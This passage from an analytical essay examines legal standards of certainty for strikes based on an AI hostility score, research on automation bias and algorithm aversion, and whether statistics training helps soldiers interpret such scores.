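Haque sets a higher minimum, which he calls reasonable belief. The evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he is not, and it must also be substantial enough to justify forming a belief at all. A score of 59 percent would probably fail both tests, because the odds are only 1.44 to 1 and the score may be based on a few seconds of video.

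Above that minimum, Haque requires more certainty when less is at stake. One of his examples involves three armed men. If they pose no immediate threat, a soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, he must be "reasonably confident" that they are. Reasonable belief is enough only if he thinks they are about to attack a substantially larger number, such as a whole platoon. A hostility score does not meet even this last condition, because men can be hostile without being about to attack anyone.

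Schmitt and Schauss reject any fixed threshold and offer a formula as a way of thinking about the decision. An attack is justified if the value of its intended effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the harm to civilians multiplied by the probability of causing that harm. They break these probabilities into parts, including the chance that the strike will kill the person it hits. For people, this chance is usually the same whether the target is a fighter or a civilian, so it cancels out and leaves

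B × n × p > H × (1 − p).

B is the value of the intended effect, n is how reliably the men's deaths would bring it about, H is the harm of killing them if they are civilians, and p is the probability that they are lawful targets. When p is 59 percent, the strike passes if B × n is more than about 0.7 times H. If their unit could easily replace the men, so that n is only 0.5, B must be more than about 1.4 times H.

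This has the same form as the threshold in the previous section, with H/(B × n) in place of k. Schmitt and Schauss warn against using it mechanically, since nobody can measure these values. They intend it to show why an attacker may accept more doubt about a suspected commander than about an ordinary fighter.

The disagreement with Haque is clearest when someone who might be a valuable target is probably a civilian. If there is a 30 percent chance that a man is an important commander, Haque's minimum rules out an attack. The formula allows one if B × n is more than about 2.3 times H, unless the evidence is so thin that acting on it would be speculation.

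Haque defends his stricter view by arguing that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop someone who may kill. Schmitt and Schauss reply that this brings moral philosophy into the law. They base their own view on the rule of proportionality, which allows more incidental harm to civilians when an attack offers a greater military advantage. The comparison is questionable because proportionality concerns bystanders near a lawful target, while here the target himself may be a civilian. The British and Norwegian texts support taking circumstances into account, but they do not expressly permit an attack on someone who is probably a civilian.

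Leaving the standard open also has drawbacks. According to an Articles of War post, Corn argues that the US presumption loses much of its value if nobody establishes how much information is needed to overcome it. If lawyers don't give a number, the engineers who decide when the tablet should vibrate will still have to choose one, and soldiers may mistake it for a legal standard.

### Danger to the soldier

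On most of these readings, danger affects how much doubt is acceptable. The ICRC includes the urgency of the situation and the harm a mistake might do to the attacker's own forces among the relevant factors. The US Manual lists risks to friendly forces alongside risks to civilians. The ICRC also expects attackers to be as certain as they reasonably can be in the circumstances, so a platoon with a drone may have to be more certain than a platoon without one.

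Danger changes how much certainty a soldier needs and how long he can wait, but it does not make the men more likely to be hostile. A frightened soldier can easily mistake it for evidence that they are. Danger also does not always favour a strike. If the platoon can take cover while the drone looks again, doing so reduces the risk to both the platoon and the men.

The table shows how the main readings apply to a strike based on the score alone, assuming that the score is accurate, that "hostile" means a lawful target, and that the men are not yet threatening anyone.

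| Reading | Does 59 percent suffice? | What the soldier would still need |
|---|---|---|
| British "substantial doubt" | No, a 41 percent chance of error is substantial | Signs of status specific to these men, or an urgent threat |
| US Manual since 2023 | Very unlikely while he can still investigate | Feasible checks and a reasonable, good-faith assessment |
| "Reasonable certainty" | No | Much stronger evidence that the men are lawful targets |
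| Corn's preponderance | Yes, if he means over 50 percent | The checks that Article 57 requires |
| Haque | No | Enough evidence to be reasonably convinced |
| Schmitt and Schauss | Only if the target is valuable enough | An estimate of what the strike would achieve, and feasible checks |

### Relying on the score

Lawless and Nasu write in their Lieber Institute article that a soldier who identifies a target with an augmented reality device would ordinarily be entitled to rely on its data, because commanders choose the equipment and must make sure that it works. This reasoning makes sense for a rangefinder, which a soldier cannot test on patrol. It helps much less with a hostility score, because a soldier who fully trusts a score of 59 percent should still believe there is a 41 percent chance that the target is not hostile.

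A much higher score could help make a mistake reasonable. Suppose the tablet shows 97 percent, the army has recently tested the program in the same district, and the video shows rifles. If the men turn out to be village guards, the soldier's belief may still have been reasonable. It would be much harder to defend if he knew the army had tested the program only in another country. If his officers knew this and did not tell him, his belief might be reasonable on the information he had, while their decision to issue the program was not.

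Before relying on a score, a soldier needs to know what the program's designers meant by "hostile", whether the number applies to each man or to the group, and how often the program has been wrong in similar conditions. He also needs to know what evidence the program has already used, because a second aircraft running the same program might add little new information. None of this requires advanced mathematics, and a short briefing could cover it if the developers supplied the facts.

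A soldier's sincere belief that a target is lawful is unlikely to be enough. The US Manual requires "an honest and genuine belief", as law professor Robert Lawless explains in Articles of War, and a soldier with automation bias can have one. But the Manual also refers to what is reasonable in the circumstances, and the belief is hard to call reasonable if the soldier ignored farm tools in plain view.

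### Which policies cover targeting aids

The law of targeting applies to every attack, whatever software the attacker uses, but policies on how armies test and supervise that software are narrower. The main US policy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and requires reviews to ensure that their design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not cover decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence or recommend targets to a person. The imagined drone is such a system, so the directive would not apply to its software unless the army built that software into a weapon the directive covers.

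Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive. They recommend that a named person be accountable for each engagement in which AI helps generate targets, that operators carefully review every such target, and that these systems undergo the same legal review as other means of warfare. They also recommend training operators to recognise how the systems fail.

US targeting doctrine addresses decision support only in general terms. The Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The new text warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible whatever tool they use. It also anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions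 made with AI but does not provide them.

In June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum on AI across the national security agencies. It calls for reliable and controllable systems, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). Its scope is broad enough to include targeting aids. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. A new directive may therefore have replaced the one that Rosen and Anderson-Samways analysed, but an update on weapons would not necessarily cover software that only advises a soldier.

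## When people follow or reject an automated aid

The law expects a soldier to look for more evidence before he strikes, but an alert can make him less likely to do so. Psychologists have studied this effect since the early 1990s, mostly in aircraft cockpits, and distinguish two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, such as when a soldier on the trail overlooks a fourth man whom the drone failed to detect. If he calls for a strike on men whom the video shows carrying hoes, he makes a commission error, which means following the aid even though other evidence contradicts it.

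### How an alert cuts a search short

Without an aid, the soldier has to form a judgement from what he sees, knows about the area and hears over the radio. An alert gives him an answer before he has started. If the aid is usually right, he can usually accept its answer without making a mistake, so a good aid can strengthen the habit of not checking.

An alert also draws his attention to the people the program has marked, so he looks less at the rest of the trail. He may even look straight at contradictory evidence without noticing it, because he expects confirmation.

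Responsibility can also shift, because people often work less hard when they believe someone else is checking, and they can come to treat a machine as that other checker. The soldier may assume the developers tested the score, while the officer who approves the strike assumes the soldier watched the video.

These habits need different remedies. A soldier who never opens the video needs a reason or an order to open it, but looking longer may not help a soldier who has seen the hoes and still believes the score.

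### Evidence from flight simulators

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made the best-known measurement in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had 80 student volunteers fly a basic simulator and gave half of them a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), they told both groups that the ordinary instruments were 100 percent reliable and warned those with the computer that the computer was not.

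French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, report that students with the computer noticed 59 percent of the problems it did not flag, while students without it noticed 97 percent. The second figure shows that the problems were not hard to spot. Students with the computer had the same dials but evidently paid them less attention.

This comparison covers only problems that the computer missed, so it does not show that people always do better alone. If people caught every problem the computer announced and 59 percent of the rest, the computer would have to announce more than about 93 percent of all problems for them to beat the unaided rate of 97 percent. A fairly good aid can thus lead people to catch fewer problems than they would without it. The 59 percent might also drop as the aid improves, because people who rarely see it fail have less reason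 to check.

French and Lindsay also describe a small 1992 experiment on commission errors, which Kathleen Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani ran in a NASA simulator. An electronic checklist that read the aircraft's sensors suggested shutting down engine 1 because of fire damage, although the engine instruments showed worse damage to engine 2. Three quarters of the crews with this checklist shut down engine 1, compared with one quarter of those with a paper checklist.

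The crews with paper checklists show that the situation was confusing even without automation. If there were few crews, chance could also explain much of the gap. With eight in each group, for example, a split at least as uneven as six against two would occur about one time in eight even if the type of checklist made no difference. The cockpit recordings are better evidence of the mechanism. Crews with the electronic checklist discussed much less information before they shut down the engine, as one would expect if the suggestion had made them stop searching early.

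Professional experience does not remove the problem. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave professional pilots simulator flights in which they could make either kind of error. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on the group's results. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not prove that feeling accountable prevents errors.

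Some of these pilots also remembered cues that had never appeared. If soldiers do the same, a soldier who sincerely reports seeing a rifle may be recalling what the alert led him to expect. Investigators would need the video as well as his account to judge whether his belief was reasonable.

### Advice about whether to kill

People might take a decision to kill more seriously than a burning engine. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this with 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. They showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, and asked them to treat the task as if lives depended on it.

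Each of the 12 rounds began with eight aerial photographs, each shown for about two thirds of a second. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant chose again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had said that it could be wrong, but its advice was actually random.

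When the robot disagreed, the students changed their identification in 58 percent of cases and the online participants in 67 percent. They almost never changed it when the robot agreed. The students' initial answers were right 72 percent of the time, but when the robot disagreed, only 54 percent of their final answers were right. Among the online participants, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent, which is worse than guessing. Participants were usually right at first, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed with them. Its agreement also did harm, because it raised their confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale without giving them any information.

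The participants' behavior was more reasonable than it appears from these figures. Their mistake was to assume, without evidence, that the robot was good at the task. In the online experiment, they rated it well above themselves, and someone who believes that a partner is more accurate should usually give way in a disagreement. They also had little chance to discover their mistake, because nobody told them which answers were right. A participant who is right 70 percent of the time would disagree with a partner who guesses at random in about six of 12 rounds, and with a partner who is right 90 percent of the time in about four, a difference few people would notice.

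The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their identification in 68 percent of disagreements with a humanoid robot that talked and gestured, and in 65 percent with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. A hostility score on a tablet is much more like the text box than the humanoid robot, so a plain display would probably not keep a soldier from being swayed by the score.

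People in both experiments were less willing to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold fire, but they stress that the task did not resemble real military procedures and that soldiers might behave differently. Participants also could not examine the target again, so the experiments show how people weigh advice when they are unsure, but not whether advice stops them from looking for evidence that is still available.

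### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Soldiers did behave differently in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a close copy of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on intelligence from either the system or human intelligence officers.

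In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people than when it came from an AI system. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. He and his colleagues call this algorithm aversion and found no evidence of automation bias. This contradicts French and Lindsay, who expect military personnel to trust AI systems over their own judgement and that of their colleagues. Shereshevsky criticizes legal and ethical scholars for often making this assumption without evidence from military decisions.

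In the experiments, participants trusted the system less than they trusted human analysts, but this comparison alone does not show whether they trusted either source too much. Someone who approves 60 percent of an analyst's wrong recommendations and 50 percent of a machine's is more sceptical of the machine but still approves far too many of its mistakes. To measure automation bias directly, researchers would also have to give participants wrong recommendations along with evidence against them.

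More detailed information removed the gap between the two sources. According to the abstract, explanations also led people to evaluate the system's recommendations more thoughtfully. This would be valuable if it helped them tell good targets from bad ones. A higher approval rate alone would not be an improvement, because an explanation can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

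### Why the results differ

Part of the difference may come from how certain people need to be before they act. Holbrook and colleagues told participants that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice. If wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire are about equally bad, the threshold for a strike is about 50 percent. Participants rated their initial confidence at only about 55 out of 100, so a little trust in the robot could easily push them across the threshold.

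A strike that will also kill bystanders requires much more certainty. Suppose a participant in the Israeli study believes that human analysts are right 95 percent of the time and the system 90 percent. If a strike requires 80 percent certainty, he approves it whichever source recommends it. If likely harm to bystanders raises the requirement to 93 percent, he approves it only when an analyst recommends it. Algorithm aversion would then appear to increase with the stakes, although his opinion of the system had not changed.

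Whether people follow an aid also depends on the kind of question it answers. They may expect a machine to do well at a perceptual task such as remembering a symbol, but accepting the deaths of bystanders is a moral decision. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, found that participants often doubted a computer's grasp of right and wrong. None of those with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. This fits the Israeli result, but it is weak evidence about what they did, because people seldom describe themselves that way. Soldiers may accept a hostility score more readily than an instruction to strike, because the score looks like an answer to a perceptual question.

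Difficulty does not fully explain why people follow an automated aid. In Holbrook's experiments, participants who changed their minds had initially been less confident, so doubt about their own judgement mattered. The students in the 1999 simulator had little reason for doubt, because the instruments were reliable and easy to read. They missed problems because they were not looking at the instruments, and greater confidence would not have helped them.

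The best recent test gives only limited support to the many writers who also blame time pressure. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the University of Pennsylvania gave people seven reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI chatbot, which randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. In the first of three experiments, people without the chatbot solved 46 percent of the problems. Those with access solved 71 percent when its answer was right and 32 percent when it was wrong. Access also made them more confident, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

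In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each problem. Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 75 percent of the time without the limit and 72 percent with it. The odds of following a wrong answer were about 2.9 to 1 without the limit and 2.6 to 1 with it, although Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, claims that the limit roughly tripled them.

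The time limit did harm people's own reasoning, as accuracy on problems without the chatbot fell from 47 to 33 percent. Haste can therefore lead to more bad decisions even if people rely on an aid no more than before. The experiment also gave students 30 seconds, not the six minutes a soldier might have, and used puzzles that most people get wrong without help. It does not rule out that time pressure affects reliance on an aid in combat, where checking might mean launching another drone or calling headquarters.

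Shaw and Nave had more success in their third experiment, when they paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. The experiment cannot separate the effects of money and feedback. Immediate feedback would be hard to provide after real strikes.

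Finally, all these decisions were hypothetical. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the Israeli project as an experimental survey with simulated scenarios. A survey participant can refuse a strike without annoying a superior or endangering a platoon. Abraham's sources said that officers rushed through Lavender's targets under pressure from superiors. Their accounts and the Israeli experiments could both be accurate, because an officer may distrust a system and still approve its targets when his unit expects him to.

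### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Accidents show what people did under real pressure, but not how often people defer to machines, because someone who rejects a false alarm rarely becomes famous. One exception is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly disbelieved a computer warning of an American missile launch and did not report it to his superiors as an attack (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*).

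French and Lindsay use two shootdowns as examples of automation bias. In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. French and Lindsay write that the ship's Aegis system misidentified the plane as an F-14 fighter, and that none of the 18 people in the command crew disagreed with the computer, although the plane was transmitting civilian signals.

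The official American investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded instead that Aegis had worked as designed. Its recorded data showed the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. The crew, not Aegis, identified the airliner as an F-14, after an operator linked it to a military transponder signal that probably came from another aircraft.

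According to these findings, the crew misread correct data. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and expected an attack from the air. Distrusting the computer more would not have helped, because its altitude readings were among the best evidence that the plane was harmless. The case better supports French's concern about labels. Once someone had called the plane an F-14, others interpreted what they saw to fit that label, although it came from a person rather than the computer.

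The Patriot shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq fit French and Lindsay's description better. Drawing on Peter Singer's book *Wired for War*, they write that the American air-defence system misidentified two allied planes as Iraqi rockets, and that soldiers who could have vetoed the launches were unwilling to overrule the computer. One was a British Tornado, whose two crewmen died. The British inquiry confirmed that Patriot had wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

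The soldiers had less chance to correct the mistake than the word "veto" suggests. They had about a minute to decide, thought the missile was coming towards them, and received no signal identifying the Tornado as friendly. They followed a wrong classification, but a commission error also requires ignoring clear evidence against it, and it is doubtful that they did. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software, so the soldiers' reliance on it was partly army policy.

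### Minab and the Chinese ship

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to control decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Two incidents from that year's war with Iran seem to support this view, but the public knows little about AI's role in either.

Gupta cites a Washington Post report that the girls' school in Minab was on a US target list. Nobody has established publicly that the Maven system put it there. A former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming that it did, because the site had probably been on such lists for years. A preliminary Pentagon review attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error about the location.

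Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that the school was one of 1,000 targets that US forces struck on the first day. Palantir, the company behind Maven, has since changed the software to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. The change suggests that outdated intelligence could get through the earlier version. However, an old mistake on a list could have led to the same strike without AI if nobody had checked it. The strike would be a case of automation bias only if someone relied on Maven's output instead of checking, or believed it despite evidence that the building was a school. The published accounts do not describe what the people who approved the target saw.

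The other incident became public on 18 September, when CNN reported that US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Keating's summary of the report, an analyst using AI had misidentified the ship's cargo, and the military believed it included components for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error, and one of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war.

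Keating thinks this looks like a typical case of automation bias, but he says outsiders don't know exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. The software may have invented the cargo and the analyst may have failed to check. The analyst may also have given the software bad information, or misunderstood a correct answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts hid uncertainty and failed to question their sources long before AI. In her view, AI makes it much easier for them to feel confident while knowing less about where their information comes from.

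## Does teaching statistics help people read a score?

Some research supports the probability classes that Eichler and Thompson propose. Psychologists have good evidence that people misread figures such as 59 percent and that short lessons help them solve problems on paper, but there is much less evidence that the lessons change how anyone uses an automated aid.

### How people misread 59 percent

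Eichler and Thompson's two soldiers either round 59 percent up to certainty or treat it as a coin toss. Fifty percent is close to 59, but people often say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, notes that such answers become much rarer when people can answer "don't know". A soldier who takes 59 percent to mean "nobody knows" will ignore it, and he may ignore 70 percent for the same reason.

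A soldier may also judge the aid by one outcome, as voters judged the 2016 election forecasts. Suppose three men with a score of 59 turn out to be shepherds. If 59 percent of groups with that score are hostile, a group will be harmless 41 times in 100. If only 30 percent are hostile, it will be harmless 70 times in 100. A soldier who thought the two rates equally likely should now put the chance that the lower one is right at 63 percent. That justifies continuing to count outcomes, but hardly justifies switching off the drone. Three harmless groups in a row would raise the chance to 83 percent.

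The most serious mistake is to confuse the share of hostile people whom the aid flags with the share of flagged people who are hostile. Psychologists call this the inverse fallacy. In the classic example, from medicine, 1 percent of women in a screening programme have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 percent of women with cancer and 9.6 percent of women without it. A woman who tests positive therefore has about an 8 percent chance of having cancer, yet 95 of 100 physicians estimated it at between 70 and 80 percent.

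Many psychologists explain this as neglect of the base rate. Mandel thinks the inverse fallacy fits the physicians' answers better, because those answers are close to the 80 percent in the question. He also cites an experiment he ran with Gaëlle Villejoubert. They kept the base rates equal, so neglecting them could not cause an error, but most people still answered wrongly. Telling soldiers to remember the base rate may therefore not be enough if they have mistaken one question for the other.

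Experience does little to stop people misreading probabilities. In 1998, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced physicians, including heads of departments, how likely a patient with a positive bowel cancer test was to have the disease. They all had the same figures, from which the correct answer was about 5 percent, but their answers ranged from 1 to 99 percent.

### Counting people instead

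Counts make it much easier to avoid confusing the share of hostile people that software flags with the share of its flags that are right. Suppose a drone observes 1,000 people, of whom 50 are hostile, and its software flags 90 percent of the hostile people and 10 percent of the others. It flags 45 hostile people and 95 harmless ones, so only 45 of the 140 flags, or 32 percent, are right. Of the 860 people without a flag, five are hostile.

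The manufacturer could truthfully advertise this aid as 90 percent accurate, because it classifies 900 of the 1,000 people correctly. A soldier who read the advertisement might expect 90 percent of its flags to be correct.

Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. An observer would get them by counting people as they came along, without deciding beforehand how many hostile and harmless people to include. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, point out that the observer then needs only the 45 and the 95, because both numbers already reflect the base rate.

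Other counts can mislead. If engineers test the software on 100 hostile and 100 harmless people, it flags 90 hostile people and 10 harmless ones, so 90 percent of its flags are right. That percentage doesn't apply to the valley. Rewriting 59 percent as "59 out of 100" doesn't reveal the base rate either.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this type to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. An answer counted only if it was correct and the student's notes showed a valid method. Without any teaching, students solved 16 percent of the problems that used percentages and 46 percent of those that used natural frequencies. In a later experiment (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1999), physicians also answered correctly 46 percent of the time with frequencies.

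These results are better than the average in McDowell and Jacobs's 2017 meta-analysis. In that analysis, 4 percent of people solved such problems when the numbers were given as probabilities and 24 percent when they were given as natural frequencies, so most people failed even with the easier version.

The students' wrong methods matter as much as their success rate. Applied to the drone, the three main ones give very different answers.

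| Method | Chance that a flagged person is hostile |
|---|---|
| Correct: hostile people flagged, divided by everyone flagged | 32% |
| Hostile people flagged, divided by everyone observed | 4.5% |
| Share of hostile people flagged | 90% |
| Share of hostile people flagged, minus share of harmless people flagged | 80% |

The most common mistake gives an answer of 4.5 percent. A soldier who made it would dismiss a flag that deserved a closer look, while the other two mistakes would make him trust the flag far too much. Poor statistical reasoning can therefore lead to either algorithm aversion or over-reliance.

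### Lessons and how long they last

In 2001, Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer tested whether people could learn Bayesian reasoning in one session of one to two hours. By Mandel's account, people improved greatly at first whether they learned Bayes' formula or learned to draw the counts as a grid or a branching tree. Those who learned to draw the counts did just as well five weeks later in two experiments and three months later in another, while those who learned the formula forgot much of it, except in one study that paid bonuses.

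Ruscio, in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, found a similar pattern among 113 students. Four teaching methods worked equally well on the day of the lesson, but four weeks later the students who had learned the formula solved fewer problems than the others. An army that wants soldiers to remember the lesson until deployment should therefore teach them to draw the tree.

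Newer research compares courses in more detail. Steib, Buechter and colleagues (2025) tested four courses across five experimental conditions in *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*. Such comparisons can help an army choose a course, but they do not test whether soldiers who take it would use a targeting aid any better.

Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, tested training that was closer to the proposed classes. He taught 43 trainees at the Canadian Forces School for Military Intelligence to draw tree diagrams of counts. In two of the three courses, the examples were about detecting an insurgent. The trainees solved eight problems before the tutorial and eight similar ones right after it.

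In each problem, a stranger belonged to either group A or group B. The trainees learned how common some trait was in each group and whether the stranger had it. They estimated the probability that the stranger belonged to each group, then chose one. For example, if 42 percent of group A and 2 percent of group B have the trait, a stranger with it has a 95 percent chance of belonging to A. Someone who commits the inverse fallacy answers 42 percent for A and 2 percent for B, although the two probabilities must add up to 100 percent.

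Before the tutorial, the two estimates added up to 91 percent on average, and afterwards to 99 percent. The worst performers improved most. The trainees' choices also became more consistent with their own estimates. Before the tutorial, 47 percent of them chose, at least once, a group they had just rated as less likely. Afterwards, 17 percent still did, which suggests that understanding a number and acting on it are separate skills, even in a classroom.

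Mandel had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. He also tested the trainees immediately, so he couldn't measure how much they remembered later. The most important limitation for targeting is that groups A and B were always the same size. The trainees learned how to handle uneven base rates, but the test never required it. Most of the drone's flags are wrong because the base rates are uneven.

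The consistency measure also needs careful interpretation, because choosing the likelier group is sensible when the task is only to guess, but a soldier who did the same when deciding on a strike would attack at a probability of just 51 percent. Soldiers need to learn about the harm each mistake would do as well as about probability.

### Forecasters and intelligence analysts

Forecasting tournaments provide stronger evidence that training can improve judgements about real events. In contests sponsored by the US intelligence community, volunteers estimated the probability of political and military events, and researchers scored the estimates once the outcomes were known. Mandel cites work by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which rules of thumb, such as not answering fifty-fifty merely because one is unsure, improved accuracy. Welton Chang and colleagues later reported that, across four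 years of tournaments, training that took less than an hour reduced forecasters' error scores by 6 to 11 percent compared with a control group.

The gain was modest but consistent, and it lasted far longer than a classroom test. But the forecasters had advantages that a platoon lacks. They could spend days on a question, search for information and revise their estimates, and they eventually found out whether they had been right.

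Training can fail when it teaches a poor method. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique that American and British intelligence agencies recommend for countering bias. Analysts enter the evidence in a grid, rate how well each item fits each hypothesis, and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

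The researchers randomly assigned 50 British analysts to use the technique after training or to work without it. The task resembled the problem on the trail. A detainee came from one of four tribes, two hostile and two friendly. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. If the characteristics were independent within each tribe, the correct answer was about a 54 percent chance that the detainee was hostile.

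Trained analysts' probability estimates for the four tribes were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 points for untrained analysts, a difference that chance could explain. The trained analysts' four estimates added up to 177 percent on average, and the untrained analysts' to 154 percent. The training helped analysts judge which characteristics were informative, but this did not make their estimates more accurate.

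One likely reason is that the technique leaves out evidence that supports a hypothesis and has no step for the base rate. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that its results will differ from those of Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others.

Statistical correction worked better than the training. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaged all 50 analysts' answers. The two steps reduced the average error from 23 to 9 points. But averaging also made random answers more accurate, so most of the benefit of averaging came from cancelling out extreme errors rather than from combining the analysts' insight.

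Someone who ignored the detainee's characteristics and copied the tribes' population shares would have missed the correct probabilities by just under 10 points on average. That is about as accurate as the corrected average of 50 professionals and much more accurate than a typical professional. Teaching people to start from the base rate would have been more useful than teaching them the grid, at least in a task where the base rate was printed on the page.

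### From the classroom to the tablet

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's students could take notes on paper, and they spent an average of 73 minutes on the first 15 problems, or almost five minutes each. A soldier on the trail may have about five minutes in total, and he must also warn the platoon and find cover. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, a 30-second limit harmed people's unaided reasoning. None of the teaching experiments tested people who were exhausted or afraid.

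Eichler and Thompson compare the necessary preparation to training "muscle memory". The comparison is plausible for a simple habit, such as always opening the video before choosing an option. Drawing a tree of counts is a slower skill, and two hours in a classroom may not make it automatic.

The evidence from soldiers with a live display is not encouraging, although it concerns the display's design, not training. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) reports results from 29 of the 36 active-duty soldiers tested in a virtual street. A figure in camouflage walked towards each soldier, who had to decide whether it was friendly or an enemy. In some rounds, a bar or a row of ten dots above the figure showed how likely it was to be an enemy. The researchers expected the dots to work best, because many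 people find counts easier to understand than percentages.

There was little evidence that either readout, the bar or the dots, changed the overall error rate, but both changed the kind of mistakes soldiers made. When the camouflage pattern was unmixed but the figure started far away, soldiers without the readout were cautious about calling it an enemy. About 18 percent of their "enemy" decisions were wrong, compared with 38 percent of their "friendly" ones. With the readout, this caution disappeared, and about 39 percent of "enemy" decisions were wrong with the bar and 33 percent with the dots.

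These estimates are imprecise, but their direction is worrying. The readout became more accurate as the figure approached, so the soldiers may have relied on it most when it was least reliable. They took an average of 3.3 seconds to respond, which leaves no time for arithmetic. The dots were also only another way to display a percentage. Six filled dots out of ten don't show how many harmless people receive the same score, which is the information that makes natural frequencies useful.

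Statistics lessons may also improve soldiers' test answers without changing how much they rely on an aid. A course on Bayes' rule would not have made the students in Skitka's flight simulator check their dials. To test whether the lessons help, researchers would have to teach half of a group of soldiers and test everyone weeks later with an aid that was sometimes wrong. The lessons would have worked only if the trained soldiers rejected more of the wrong alerts than the untrained soldiers did, without rejecting more of the right ones.

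### When nobody knows the error rates

Classroom problems supply the figures needed to solve them. On patrol, a soldier may not know how many people in the area are hostile or how often the aid wrongly flags people who aren't. Without those two numbers, the soldier can't calculate what share of the aid's flags are correct, even if it still flags 90 percent of hostile people.

| Base rate | 5% of harmless people flagged | 10% flagged | 20% flagged |
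|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| 5% | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| 20% | 82% | 69% | 53% |

A soldier who had mastered Bayes' rule could reproduce this table but not tell which cell applied to him. An intelligence officer might say that there are "few" fighters in the valley, which could mean 1 percent or 20 percent. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science*, Dhami, Mandel and colleagues (2015) consider the intelligence community's emphasis on verbal probabilities ineffective and recommend exploring the use of numbers where feasible. A number would help the soldier only if the officer had evidence for it and engineers had not already included it in the score.

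The soldier might instead try to infer the base rate from the flags themselves. If the aid flags 90 percent of hostile people and 10 percent of the others, then

base rate = (share of people flagged − 0.10) / 0.80.

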